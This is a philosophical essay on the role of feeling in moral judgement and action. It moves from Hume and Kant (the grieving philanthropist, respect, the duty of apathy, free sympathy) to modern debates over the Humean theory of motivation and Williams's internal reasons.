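A rationalist may object that this account still relies on reason. The master needs to know some history and work out what he would have felt in ancient Rome. Hume himself writes that "the judgment" corrects the inequalities of people's feelings. The verdict on Brutus now looks like a belief about what someone would feel under certain conditions, and a person could hold that belief while feeling nothing.

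A Humean can reply that reason redirects the feeling but doesn't supply it. By reasoning, the master learns whose feelings to share and how Brutus affected those people. If he did not care at all how other people fared, he could know all this and still not prefer Brutus to a tyrant. Hume makes the same division in his appendix, where reason shows which qualities are useful and a feeling for human happiness leads us to favour them over harmful ones. For example, people have to find out who attacked first before they can decide whether to blame a killer, but blaming him is a separate step.

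This reply explains why there would be nothing to correct if nobody felt anything, just as nobody could correct for apparent size without ever having seen an object. But it does not show that every corrected judgement is a feeling. Suppose the master finds Roman history tedious, and judges Brutus admirable only because he has admired similar men he knew. Hume could say that this judgement depends on earlier feelings. But if it is now just a belief, and such beliefs do not move people by themselves, then this moral judgement does not either, which would undermine the argument Hume began with.

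Chamberlain argues in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”* that people automatically feel the same calm approval towards every instance of a beneficial trait, near or far. The servant excites stronger love and kindness, but these are not moral feelings, and the master leaves them out when he gives his opinion of the two men. On this reading, nobody needs to correct a moral feeling, and every sincere moral judgement still expresses one.

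Chamberlain defends this as a reading of the *Enquiry*, and concedes that the *Treatise* appears in places to say that people correct the moral sentiments themselves. But even in the *Enquiry*, Hume compares virtue in the distant past to a fixed star, which people may know by reason to be as bright as the sun but which gives their senses neither light nor heat. Chamberlain could answer that only the warmer feelings are missing and that a calm approval remains. But Hume admits that calm passions are hard to tell from beliefs, and an approval that calm would be just as hard to distinguish.

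### When the heart does not follow

Hume accepts that a master may judge Brutus a better man than his servant and still love the servant more. He says that people seldom love heartily what is far away and does not benefit them, and that few can forgive someone who opposes their interests, however justified the opposition. When people cannot change their feelings, they correct only their language. A visitor may dislike a badly planned house because he sympathises with the owner, and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

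Hume says these general judgements are good enough in "company, in the pulpit, on the theatre, and in the schools". These are mostly places where people talk, but his argument against the rationalists depends on moral judgements affecting what people do. He can answer that even a weak influence on action counts. Hume points out that even a very selfish man, out for a walk, would rather step on the pavement than on the gouty toes of someone he has no quarrel with.

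Hume also thinks it fortunate that people usually favour those close to them, because anyone who tried to care equally about everyone would spread their affections too thinly to do much for anybody. This is a reasonable defence of a mother who looks after her own children first. It is less persuasive when a stranger abroad needs money far more than a neighbour does, or when one identified victim attracts more help than a large number of others, as psychologists have since found in experiments. A Humean can reply that the donor's sympathy needs correcting in such cases, but Hume has already conceded that the correction may change only what the donor says.

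## What feeling does in Kant's account of moral action

Hume conceded that people's feelings often fail to follow their corrected judgements, so someone may judge that a stranger deserves help and still feel little for him. Kant thought such a person can help anyway, because awareness of a duty can move people whatever they feel. His best-known example is a kind man who has stopped caring about others but still helps them out of duty.

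### The philanthropist

In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes people so sympathetic that they enjoy spreading happiness, with no thought of gain or admiration. He calls their kindness amiable and says it deserves praise and encouragement, but denies that it has true moral worth. He then supposes that grief clouds the mind of one such man until other people's troubles no longer touch him. The man still has the means to help, and although he no longer feels any inclination to, he "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps because it is his duty. Kant says the man's action has genuine moral worth only then.

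Kant uses the case of the grieving philanthropist to separate duty from inclination, two motives that usually lead to the same action. A shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else may do so because honesty is good for business, and this is easy to suspect because nobody supposes he loves his customers. The philanthropist's motive is harder to judge because he wants to help people for their own sake. While he is cheerful, nobody can tell whether he would help without that wish. When grief removes it, he still helps people out of duty.

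*Kant's Taxonomy of the Emotions* collects four reasons why Kant thought inclinations such as sympathy have no moral worth of their own. An inclination may favour something wrong, and it may be missing when someone needs help. People do not choose their inclinations, so having kind ones is a matter of luck. And someone can act on a kind inclination without caring about morality.

*Kant on Rational Sympathy* (Vilhauer, 2024) cites an example from Barbara Herman that illustrates most of this. An onlooker sees a thief struggling to carry his loot and, moved by sympathy, helps him. Her sympathy may be as warm as the philanthropist's, but she does not care whether the thief ought to have her help. If he had been an honest removal man, she would have done the right thing, but only by luck.

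A Humean could reply that the onlooker has not sympathised widely enough. If she took up the general point of view, she would also feel for the owners of the silver in the sack. Kant would then ask what makes her take up that point of view on a day when she feels nothing for the owners.

Kant's contemporary, the poet Friedrich Schiller, made fun of this doctrine in verses about a man who enjoys helping his friends and therefore doubts that he is virtuous. The man is told to try to despise them and then do his duty with aversion. As Vilhauer points out, Kant never suggests that people should avoid sympathy or cultivate dislike. The philanthropist in his example did not choose to lose his sympathy, and Kant does not recommend his condition, which he calls deadly. The example also does not cover someone who helps from duty and enjoys it. Kant later wrote that people who often do good to others,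 and see it succeed, come to love them, so a man who followed Kant's advice would probably grow fond of the friends he helped.

Schiller's joke still points to a real worry about the *Groundwork*, which seems to imply that someone without sympathy could do everything morality requires. The implication comes from Kant's second example, a man of cold temperament who bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do the same. By helping from duty, this man can acquire a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament would give him. Many readers have found this view too detached for friendship or family life.

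### Respect

According to Kant, the philanthropist acts from respect for the moral law, or categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Kant expected critics to accuse him of hiding behind an obscure feeling. He answered in a footnote that respect is a feeling, but one that people produce in themselves through a concept of reason. It is an effect of the law on them, and the law does not depend on it.

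Kant explains the role of feeling in moral action in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Suppose a surgeon made a mistake during an operation and is wondering whether to tell the patient. He would like to avoid a complaint. Kant counts this wish as self-love, which is natural. The moral law only limits self-love, so the surgeon may look after his own interests as far as duty allows.

But the surgeon may also think that a man of his brilliance does not have to explain himself to anybody. Kant calls this self-conceit. The surgeon treats his own wishes as if they were a law for everyone and thinks highly of himself without first asking whether he has acted rightly. Kant says the moral law "strikes down" self-conceit altogether, because nobody is entitled to self-esteem before acting rightly.

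The surgeon therefore feels pain when he recognises that he must tell her. Kant thinks we can know this without observation. Inclinations rest on feeling, so whatever thwarts them must also affect feeling, and the effect is a kind of pain. When the recognition hurts the surgeon's good opinion of himself, the pain is humiliation.

A reprimand from the hospital's director could humiliate him too, but the moral law's demand comes from his own reason. By recognising that demand, he learns that he can act against his interests without anyone forcing him to, and Kant thinks this is elevating. Respect combines the humiliation with the elevation. God could not feel respect, because God has no inclinations for the law to thwart.

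Kant is shrewder in his observations about respect for other people than in his proof. He quotes the French writer Fontenelle, "I bow before a great man, but my mind does not bow," and adds that his own mind does bow, whether he likes it or not, before a humble man more upright than himself. The surgeon might feel this towards a trainee nurse who reported her own error that morning. He might also start looking for faults in her. Kant noticed that people do this, even with the dead, to make respect easier to bear. Kant says the surgeon's respect is really for the law, which her example shows that people can obey.

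### Whether the feeling moves anyone

Kant's readers disagree about whether the feeling of respect moves the surgeon to tell the truth or only results from his accepting that he must. Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, credits papers by Andrews Reath and Richard McCarty with giving the current debate its momentum. Intellectualists such as Reath hold that recognising the moral law's authority moves the surgeon, and that the feeling is a side effect. Affectivists such as McCarty hold that the feeling itself moves him, and has to be stronger than his opposing inclinations.

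Both sides can quote Kant. He insists that the law must determine the will directly, and that an action which depends on some prior feeling obeys only the letter of the law. He also says that respect is "morality itself subjectively considered as a motive", not a separate motive to morality. Yet in the same chapter he calls respect a feeling and the only moral motive, and says that it weakens the inclinations that get in the way of following the law.

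Ware describes a difficulty for anyone who thinks the feeling helps motivate moral action. A driver who wants to speed sees a police officer and slows down. Slowing down annoys her, but the annoyance cannot be why she did it, because she had already decided to avoid a fine. The surgeon's humiliation may likewise come too late to explain his honesty. Ware thinks scholars have left this worry unresolved, partly because they picture motives as forces in a battle. He proposes looking at the feeling from the surgeon's own point of view, and describes the loss of self-conceit as a kind of disillusionment. The surgeon stops believing that his talent exempts him, and so loses his best excuse for keeping quiet.

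Goy, in *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect*, gives respect a larger role. On her account, it moves people to act and also lets them, even children and the uneducated, appreciate the worth of morality without working out a moral judgement.

Kant's comparison with a pair of scales suggests a position between the two camps. He says that respect makes the law relatively heavier by removing a counterweight. If someone takes a kilogram out of one pan, the other sinks with nothing added to it. The surgeon's humiliation could help him in the same way by weakening the conceit that kept him silent, while his recognition of the duty moves him to speak. This fits Kant's remark that respect is a "positive, though indirect, effect" of the law on feeling.

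Kant later went further in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he says that every decision passes from the idea of an action to the deed through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. This is hard to reconcile with the view that feeling only accompanies the decision, so the affectivists seem to be right, at least about his later work.

If they are right, Kant is closer to Hume than most people suppose. Both would hold that nobody acts without some feeling, but they would disagree about whether reason can produce one by itself. Hume could say that the surgeon's respect is really a calm passion, such as a settled dislike of lying. Kant had no explanation of how reason produces a feeling. According to Ware, he is reported to have told students that finding an explanation would be like finding the philosopher's stone, and in the *Groundwork* he said it was beyond human understanding. He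 added that nobody can prove that reason cannot produce a feeling, because people understand causes only within experience. This protects his theory from refutation but gives Hume no reason to accept it. On his own view of causes, Hume could not rule out the possibility in advance either.

### The duty of apathy

Most feelings do not come from reason, and Kant thought affects, which prevent reflection, were dangerous. Formosa quotes Kant's example of a rich man whose servant clumsily breaks a beautiful crystal goblet. If the man compared this loss with all the pleasures his wealth brings him, he would think nothing of it. Instead he gives himself over to this one feeling, and it seems to him that his whole happiness is gone.

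Kant contrasts anger, which is an affect, with hatred, which is a lasting passion. He compares a passion to a stream that digs ever deeper into its bed. If the rich man shouts at his servant and apologises at supper, he has shown a weakness, but he has a vice if a year later he is still quietly making sure that nobody else employs the servant.

Kant says people have a duty not to let their feelings and inclinations govern them, which he calls the duty of apathy. He knew the word had a bad reputation, and he distinguished moral apathy from indifference. In a person with moral apathy, feelings lose their influence over moral decisions only because respect for the law is stronger than all of them together. Someone could therefore fulfil the duty while having many feelings, some intense, provided that she could still think. Formosa clarifies this by discussing grief. Kant does not ask a widow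 to stop grieving, but he warns against deliberately brooding on grief as something that will end only with one's own life.

Kant says that even enthusiasm for a good cause can become an affect, which glitters for a moment and leaves exhaustion behind. But he did not want to fill life with moral effort. He made fun of the "fantastically virtuous" man who thinks it a moral question whether to eat fish or meat, or drink beer or wine.

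Kant advised turning one's attention elsewhere. He describes a man who sets aside a vague feeling of uneasiness and gets on with the day's business, and the patient could try the same on the evening before her operation. Formosa notes that this cannot prevent every affect. Someone poked in the back is angry before he has time to do anything about it.

Kant also admitted that some people are calm by nature and find apathy easier. This is awkward for him, since he denied kind feelings moral worth partly because having them is a matter of luck. His best answer is that we can measure the strength of a person's virtue only by the obstacles she has to overcome. A hot-tempered woman who controls her temper would then deserve more credit than a woman who is naturally calm.

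### What people must already be able to feel

Kant thinks nobody can have a duty to acquire moral feeling, conscience, love of other people or self-respect, because a person who lacked these feelings or capacities could not be aware of having any duties.

Moral feeling is the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure merely because an action agrees or conflicts with duty. Kant thinks everyone has this capacity, and says that a person without it would be "morally dead". People can still have a duty to strengthen it, just as they can have a duty to pay more attention to their conscience.

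Kant objects to calling moral feeling a moral sense, because a sense gives knowledge of an object and moral feeling does not. Earlier, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he had argued that people who explain morality by the contentment of the virtuous and the remorse of the wicked have the order wrong. A man must already be at least half honest to feel remorse, so his idea of duty cannot come from it. This argument works well against someone who thinks that people are good for the sake of peace of mind. It is weaker against Hume, who starts with the pleasure people take in someone else's good character, which a spectator can feel without thinking of duty.

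Kant's remarks on love also answer part of the complaint that he was cold. Nobody can love on command, so the commandment to love one's neighbour cannot require a feeling. He takes it to mean that people should do good to their neighbours, and that love will follow as a habit.

### Free and infectious sympathy

Kant agreed with Hume that people catch feelings from one another, as the patient's brother caught her fear, and compared this to the spread of warmth or contagious disease. He called this kind of sympathy unfree and said nobody has a duty to feel it. He praised an imaginary Stoic who refuses to share a suffering friend's pain when he cannot help. If the brother cannot relieve his sister's pain and lets it infect him, two people suffer instead of one, and Kant said there cannot be a duty to increase the world's ills.

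Kant also describes a free kind of sympathy, based on practical reason, which is a duty. *A Good Enough Heart* (Thomason, 2017) quotes his claim that people have a duty to "sympathize actively" in the fate of others and, to that end, an indirect duty to cultivate their natural compassion. They should seek out the places where poor people live, and should not avoid sick-rooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. Kant adds that nature gave people such feelings to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

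This last remark is surprising, because the thought of duty alone was enough to make the philanthropist act. If respect can provide everything that morality needs, it is unclear what compassion adds.

Many commentators hold that sympathy aids moral action. A brother who feels for his sister may notice that she has not touched her lunch, while one who feels nothing may miss it, however willing he is to do his duty. On this account, sympathy draws his attention to her need, and duty supplies the motive. Kant's philanthropist, who helps others without feeling sympathy, is consistent with this account because he already knows that people are in distress.

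Fahmy (2009), in *Active Sympathetic Participation*, thinks this understates the duty. She argues that taking part in other people's joys and troubles is a duty in its own right because it lets people respond to one another with sensitivity and understanding. The brother would then have a duty to talk with his sister about her fear even if he could offer no practical help.

Fahmy's argument depends partly on how Kant is translated. In the usual English version, free sympathy is the capacity and will "to share in others' feelings". She points out that Kant's verb, *mitteilen*, mainly means to communicate, and that he says people do it with each other. She takes him to mean communicating in view of one's feelings. This reading makes the duty more plausible, since the brother can decide to speak openly and kindly but can't simply decide to feel what his sister feels.

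Fahmy also explains what cultivating sympathy might involve, admitting that she goes beyond what Kant wrote. She thinks people should notice what they feel for others and ask whether they can approve of it, since a clever lawyer, for example, may have made them feel sorry for a drunk driver. They should also notice when they feel nothing, because envy or resentment may be the reason.

### Whether helping requires sympathy

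Vilhauer argues that sympathy is more than an aid. He finds the distinction between free and infectious sympathy in five texts from 1775 to 1798, and calls the two kinds rational and natural. According to Vilhauer, people who sympathise rationally imagine themselves in another person's place and connect what they imagine with the words that person uses for her feelings, until they feel something similar.

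Vilhauer thinks this is necessary because Kant requires people to adopt the permissible ends of others as their own, not merely promote them. Suppose the patient's great wish is to get back to growing dahlias. Her brother can drive her to the garden centre out of duty, which would promote her end. But by reason he can know only that growing dahlias is permissible, not that dahlias matter, so respect for the law cannot by itself make him want what she wants. He also has to want it as she conceives of it, because if he wants her to have some healthy exercise, he has a different end. In Vilhauer's solution, the brother listens to her, imagines the first flower opening as she would see it, and comes to share some of her pleasure. He can choose to do this, whereas he could not choose whether to catch her fear.

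If Vilhauer is right, respect is not enough for morality. The philanthropist who has lost all his sympathy could still give money to people in distress, but he could not make their ends his own.

But adopting someone's end may require less than this. A father can want his daughter to win her chess tournament without being able to imagine what she enjoys about chess. Vilhauer could answer that the father knows what it is like to want to win something, which is enough to put himself in her place. But then adopting someone's end would require only a limited kind of sympathy.

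The textual evidence is also mixed. Three of Vilhauer's five texts are notes on Kant's lectures, and the terms vary from one to another. One set dates from the winter of 1784–5, just before the *Groundwork* appeared, so Kant probably had some distinction between natural and rational sympathy in mind when he wrote about the philanthropist. Vilhauer suggests that the man may have lost only his natural sympathy and be helping out of rational sympathy. This reading seems strained, because Kant says that grief has extinguished *all* the man's sympathetic participation in the fate of others.

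Thomason rejects the assumption that Kant wanted people to cultivate sympathy at all. She notes that the passage about sick-rooms comes straight after the one about the Stoic. A reader who admired the Stoic too much might avoid suffering people altogether, and Kant may be telling this reader to visit them because they need help. On this reading, the brother would visit the ward for his sister's sake, not to practise feeling sorry for her, and "cultivate" would mean little more than "do not try to get rid of".

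She also doubts that the practice would work. Kant says that visitors may be unable to resist the painful feelings they meet in such places, and an overwhelmed person will struggle to reflect on what she feels. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he also warns against people who flatter themselves that their goodness of heart "needs neither spur nor bridle". In his model lesson for moral education, a pupil says that he would share happiness with everyone if he could. The teacher replies that this proves he has "a good enough heart", then checks whether he also has a good head.

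Thomason's explanation of the sick-rooms is convincing, but her account of "cultivate" is less so. Kant says people should *use* their compassionate feelings as means to a sympathy based on moral principles, which requires more than putting up with them. Formosa thinks Kant did want people to cultivate such feelings, and points to Kant's belief that repeated kindness and even ordinary politeness gradually produce real affection. Still, Kant says very little about how to cultivate them, and as Thomason observes, someone who visits the sick-rooms often enough may get used to them and feel less.

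## Whether a belief can move someone without a desire

Kant's surgeon tells his patient about the mistake because he recognises that he must. Philosophers now usually discuss such cases in terms of beliefs and desires. They ask whether the surgeon's belief that he ought to tell her could move him by itself, or whether he also needs a desire, such as the desire to be honest.

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides the Humean theory into two claims. The claim about action is that nobody acts without a desire, and that a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it are enough to produce action. The claim about reasoning is that people can reason their way to a new desire only from a desire they already have. On this view, a patient's dread of pain can lead her to want an operation, but reasoning from facts alone could never give her a new basic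 desire, one she does not have for the sake of something else.

Someone could accept the claim about action but reject the claim about reasoning. She might think the surgeon's belief produces a desire to tell the truth, and that this desire then moves him. Sinhababu objects that reason would then be the master of the passions rather than their slave.

The Humean theory matters to moral philosophers because of a puzzle that Michael Smith set out in 1994. Many of them think that moral judgements are beliefs, and many also think that a moral judgement has some power of its own to move the person who makes it. If the Humean theory is true, no belief has this power. Together, the three views imply that there are no moral judgements. People do make moral judgements, so at least one of the views must be false.

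### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith's best-known argument for the claim about action comes from an earlier article, *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987). It relies on a distinction that philosophers often trace to Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should put the margarine back. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's because people try to make the world fit them.

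Smith replaced this metaphor with a difference in how the two states behave, in a passage quoted in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009). A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. If the patient believes that her room is warm and then feels a draught, she stops believing it. If she wants the room to be warm, she still wants this when she feels the draught, and she gets up to shut the window.

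The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

Some critics attack Smith's definitions. If perceiving a draught means believing that there is one, he has used belief to explain belief. If it means only that there seems to be one, his account is wrong, because a belief can survive a contrary appearance. We can still believe a pencil is straight when it looks bent in a glass of water. David Sobel and David Copp gave the example of a basketball fan who stops wanting his team to win as soon as it starts losing, so that his desire disappears in the way Smith says a belief does. Smith could reply that he described only a tendency, and a Humean could define the difference between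 belief and desire differently.

The third step is a bigger problem. As PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes, philosophers often use "desire" for any mental state that motivates. In that sense the step is true, but Kant could accept it too, since saying that the surgeon has a "desire" to tell the truth would mean only that some mental state moves him to do so. If "desire" means something narrower, Smith has to show that a judgement of duty could not give the surgeon a goal, and the definitions do not show this. A reply in the same journal that year, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, also concluded that his arguments did not settle the central issue.

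### Desires that come from reasoning

Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that desires may accompany every action without explaining it. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over people. Others, which Nagel called motivated desires, result from thinking about something.

Suppose the patient learns that she will be on crutches for six weeks after her operation. She climbs the stairs easily today, but she moves her bed to the ground floor. Moving it shows that she wants to be comfortable next month, but Nagel would say it shows this only because we credit people with a desire for whatever they are moved to pursue. It does not follow that she had the desire first, or that it helped to move her. She may have acted because she recognised that the person on crutches would be her, and that recognition may also explain the desire. Nagel hoped to explain altruism in a similar way. If her own future needs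 can move her without a present desire, perhaps another person's needs can too.

A Humean will answer that the patient has cared about her future comfort all her life. This is plausible, and it explains why some people do not prepare for the future. A smoker may know that he himself will be ill in thirty years and not care much. Nagel can call the smoker irrational, but he still has to explain why the same knowledge moves one person and not another. The Humean, however, has not shown that the patient's lifelong concern came from an earlier desire rather than from understanding that she has a future.

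### Seeing what someone needs

Nagel's smoker and patient seem to know the same facts, but John McDowell argued that a virtuous person and someone who is not virtuous see the same situation differently. Suppose a patient keeps two night nurses talking about her garden. One realises that the patient is afraid to be alone and sits down with her. The other hears the same words and leaves to do his paperwork. On McDowell's view, the first nurse is sensitive to what kindness requires and needs no separate desire to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that the belief that moves her is part of a whole outlook on how to live. If the other nurse had fully shared this outlook, he would have stayed.

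This describes kind people well, since they often respond to someone's distress without consulting their own wishes. But a swindler may be just as quick to notice that a patient is lonely. McDowell could reply that the swindler sees her loneliness as an opportunity, while the nurse sees it as a reason to keep her company. The Humean will then ask how seeing it as a reason, in a way that guarantees some motivation, differs from noticing it and wanting to help.

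In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) argues that a Humean view fits the experience of moral deliberation better. He thinks desires direct attention, so the kind nurse may notice the patient's fear because she already cares about her patients. Her noticing would then be an effect of her desire and could not replace it.

### States that are belief and desire at once

Some philosophers think that a moral judgement is both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham named such states "besires" in 1986. Smith argued that they are incoherent, because a person who perceives that something is not so would have to lose the besire, since it is a belief, and also keep it, since it is a desire.

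Bromwich answers that the two sides of the state can concern different things. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. The same belief disposes her to be faithful, rather than to make adultery wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar reply to Margaret Little. This reply seems to meet Smith's objection, though it shows only that besires are possible, not that anyone has them.

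Bromwich goes further and claims that every belief can move people without a separate desire. She imagines a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. Yet Margot shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew this, and she is not surprised to read that the claim is false. Bromwich reasonably doubts that Margot believes it at all. But a Humean can agree that beliefs normally affect what people do and still say that, if Margot had believed it, she would have nodded because she wanted to answer honestly.

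### The depressed person who still sees her duty

Smith had another objection to besires. If judging that one should help and being motivated to help were a single state, nobody could have one without the other. Yet depressed people seem to keep the judgment and lose the motivation. Alfred Mele imagines a woman, Eve, who becomes depressed after unexpectedly losing her spouse and children. She still judges that she ought to look after her sick uncle, as she did before, but no longer has any motivation to do it. Unlike Kant's philanthropist, who overcame his insensibility and helped, Eve does not help her uncle.

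Bromwich replies that Smith merely asserts that depression leaves moral judgement intact. She cites studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and saw themselves and their future too negatively, and infers that Eve may not fully understand what she says about her uncle. This seems unlikely, because Eve could be wrong about her own worth and still know that her elderly uncle needs his dinner. If she bitterly reproaches herself for neglecting him, that is evidence that she still believes she should go.

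Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, accepts that people like Eve may exist but denies that they help the Humean, because depression can also stop people from being moved by their desires. Swartzer describes Russell Goddard, who had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy but had it so that he would be well enough for his son's wedding. On the day, he could not get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. Presumably he badly wanted to go. If a state that can leave someone unmoved cannot be a source of motivation, then desires are not sources of motivation either.

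A Humean could say that Goddard was still motivated to go, but too weakly to notice, or that he was convinced he would fail, which can stop people from trying to get what they want. Swartzer points out that the Humean's opponents can say the same about Eve, who may be slightly moved by her duty without noticing, or may think she would be no use to her uncle. Swartzer seems to be right that depression does not favour either side. Eve's example does count against anyone who thinks moral judgements *always* move people, but her judgement might be able to move her when she is well, just as Goddard's love for his son usually moved him.

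### Sinhababu on the sense of duty

Another objection to the Humean theory is that people often do things they don't want to do. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* mentions getting out of bed in the morning and keeping burdensome promises. John Searle argued that wanting to do something is quite different from thinking one has to do it whether one wants to or not. A Humean can always reply that people who keep a burdensome promise have a stronger desire to keep their promises. But Sinhababu admits that this explains only what they do, not why duty feels different from desire.

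His solution is a fuller account of desire. Besides moving people to act, desire directs their attention, so a hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table. It also brings pleasure when people vividly imagine getting what they want or learn that it has become more likely, and displeasure when they learn that it has become less likely. The feelings depend on the kind of desire: someone with a positive desire for a good meal is delighted to get it and disappointed to miss it, while someone with an aversion to missing a flight is relieved to catch it and anxious when the taxi is late.

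Vivid images make a desire stronger. Sinhababu takes this point from Hume, who illustrated it with a story about Themistocles, an Athenian who had a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' ships in a nearby port. The Athenians let only Aristides hear the plan, and when he reported that it was very advantageous but unjust, they rejected it unanimously. Hume did not think this proved a great love of justice, because the Athenians had heard the benefit described only as an "advantage", which is hard to picture. They might have voted differently if they had imagined the burning ships.

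Sinhababu uses these features to explain the sense of duty. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow, and friends invite him to a party tonight. The thought of the party excites him, while the thought of facing his students empty-handed makes him anxious. Anxiety is what people feel when they have an aversion, so Sinhababu concludes that the teacher's sense of duty is an aversion to breaking his obligations. Kant's followers also need aversions to explain why a man surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. Sinhababu thinks his theory is simpler because it explains duty with something both sides already accept.

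A more reliable teacher might not be anxious. He would regret missing the party but never seriously consider going, even though the party stirs him more than the grading does. Sinhababu explains that such a man doesn't picture himself breaking his promise, because he knows he won't, so his aversion to doing so stays calm. Sinhababu would also calmly refuse to jump from a fourth-floor window for $100. If someone offered to give $100 million to Doctors Without Borders for the same jump, he would have to think about it, and would begin to imagine the fall.

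Sinhababu's account also improves on Hume's calm passions, which Hume could attribute to people whenever their behaviour required it. Russ Shafer-Landau, an opponent of the Humean theory, describes a woman who goes to law school because she wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, and he says that the belief moved her. Humeans answer that she may have wanted to please her parents. If Sinhababu is right about desire, this answer can be checked, because a woman who wanted to please her parents should have enjoyed imagining their faces when she told them.

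It is less clear that Sinhababu has explained duty without pure reason. The teacher may have an aversion to breaking promises *because* he judges that breaking them is wrong. The aversion would then be one of Nagel's motivated desires, and it would feel the same as an aversion that didn't come from a judgment. Sinhababu can say that his theory is simpler because it leaves out this step. That is some reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show where the teacher's aversion came from.

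People's motives also tend to change when their moral judgements do. If a woman who has been protesting outside an abortion clinic is convinced by an argument that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Sinhababu can say that she was always averse to doing wrong, and has changed her mind about what is wrong. Smith has argued against explanations of this kind, although he is a Humean about action. He thinks that good people care directly about justice and the welfare of those they love, and that caring only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, is "a fetish or moral vice". Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a good person can care about both. This seems correct, since a man who visits his aunt partly because he ought to may also be fond of her.

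In *Reflective Efficacy*, Bagnoli (2018) argues from the Kantian side that Sinhababu misunderstands Kantian views of reflection and cannot account for rational deliberation or for people's authority over their own actions. On Sinhababu's theory, people do whatever they are most strongly motivated to do, and a Kantian will ask what is left for the teacher himself to decide. Sinhababu could answer that the teacher's desires are not outside forces acting on him, and that deciding is what happens when he thinks about the papers and the party and one aim proves stronger.

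Philosophers disagree about whether the Humean view is still dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it probably is, while a review of Sinhababu's *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says the days when it was the standard theory "are long gone". Philosophers also disagree about what kind of evidence would settle the dispute. Some Humeans think their theory follows from the concept of action and so holds for any possible agent. Sinhababu claims only that it is true of human beings, which makes it easier to defend but means that psychologists could refute it.

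### What this means for emotion

In the modern theory, a desire need not involve any emotion. The patient may want to return a library book before she goes into hospital and feel nothing about it. Whether the Humean theory is true therefore does not settle whether emotions such as fear and anger are good guides to what is worth doing. Even if the theory is false and McDowell's nurse needs no separate desire to help, compassion might still be what lets her see that the patient is afraid.

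Sinhababu connects desire with feeling more closely than this, and in his *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018) he explains moral concepts through feelings such as guilt and admiration. But if pleasure and anxiety are effects of desire, they are better evidence of what someone wants than of whether it is worth wanting. If the patient is relieved when the surgeon postpones the operation, she learns that she had been dreading it, but not whether she was right to. Seeing a photograph of a scar in the hospital's leaflet may make her dread the operation more, even if she already knew exactly what the scar would look like.

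## Whether reason can criticise what a person wants

Someone can accept that nobody acts without a desire and still think that some desires are irrational. Smith, a Humean about action, thinks that reason can criticise what people want for its own sake. Hume thought reason could not condemn even a man who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. They disagree about the normative question, which in the patient's case is whether she can still have a reason to go through with the operation if she does not want it and has made no mistake about the facts.

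### Petrol and gin

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person has no reason to want something unless something she already cares about supports wanting it. In *Internal and external reasons*, he imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, and he has acted rationally relative to his false belief.

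People can also have reasons they do not know about. If the patient dreads a general anaesthetic and the surgeon could use a local one, the patient has a reason to ask for the local anaesthetic, even if nobody has told her it is possible.

Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. He calls these internal reasons. An external reason would apply to her whatever her motivations were, and Williams thinks there are none.

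He counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction among a person's motivations, which need not be selfish. Deliberation, on his view, also includes more than finding means to an end. The patient can work out how to fit the operation around her sister's visit, or decide what a good summer would consist of. She can also imagine the result more vividly, which may create a desire or destroy one.

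Williams takes his example of a supposed external reason from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not take it back on learning that nothing he cares about supports enlisting. Williams argues against such claims roughly as follows:

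1. If there is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and it would then explain what he did.
2. An external reason would exist even while Owen had no motivation to enlist, so it could not explain his enlisting unless he came to believe in it.
3. This belief would bring a new motivation, and he would have to reach it by deliberating correctly, not by getting carried away by his family's speeches.
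4. Deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If he could reach the new motivation from those, the reason was internal all along.

Williams concludes that we can call people cruel, selfish or imprudent for ignoring a supposed external reason, but that calling them irrational is "bluff".

The last step is the most doubtful. McDowell replied that a person might come to see a reason through something like a conversion, without deliberating from his earlier motives, and still be seeing the matter correctly. Williams says that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from "inspiration and conversion", which makes it hard for him to say what Owen could never reach. He thinks this vagueness is a bigger problem for his opponents, who accuse Owen of irrationality and so need to say exactly where he went wrong.

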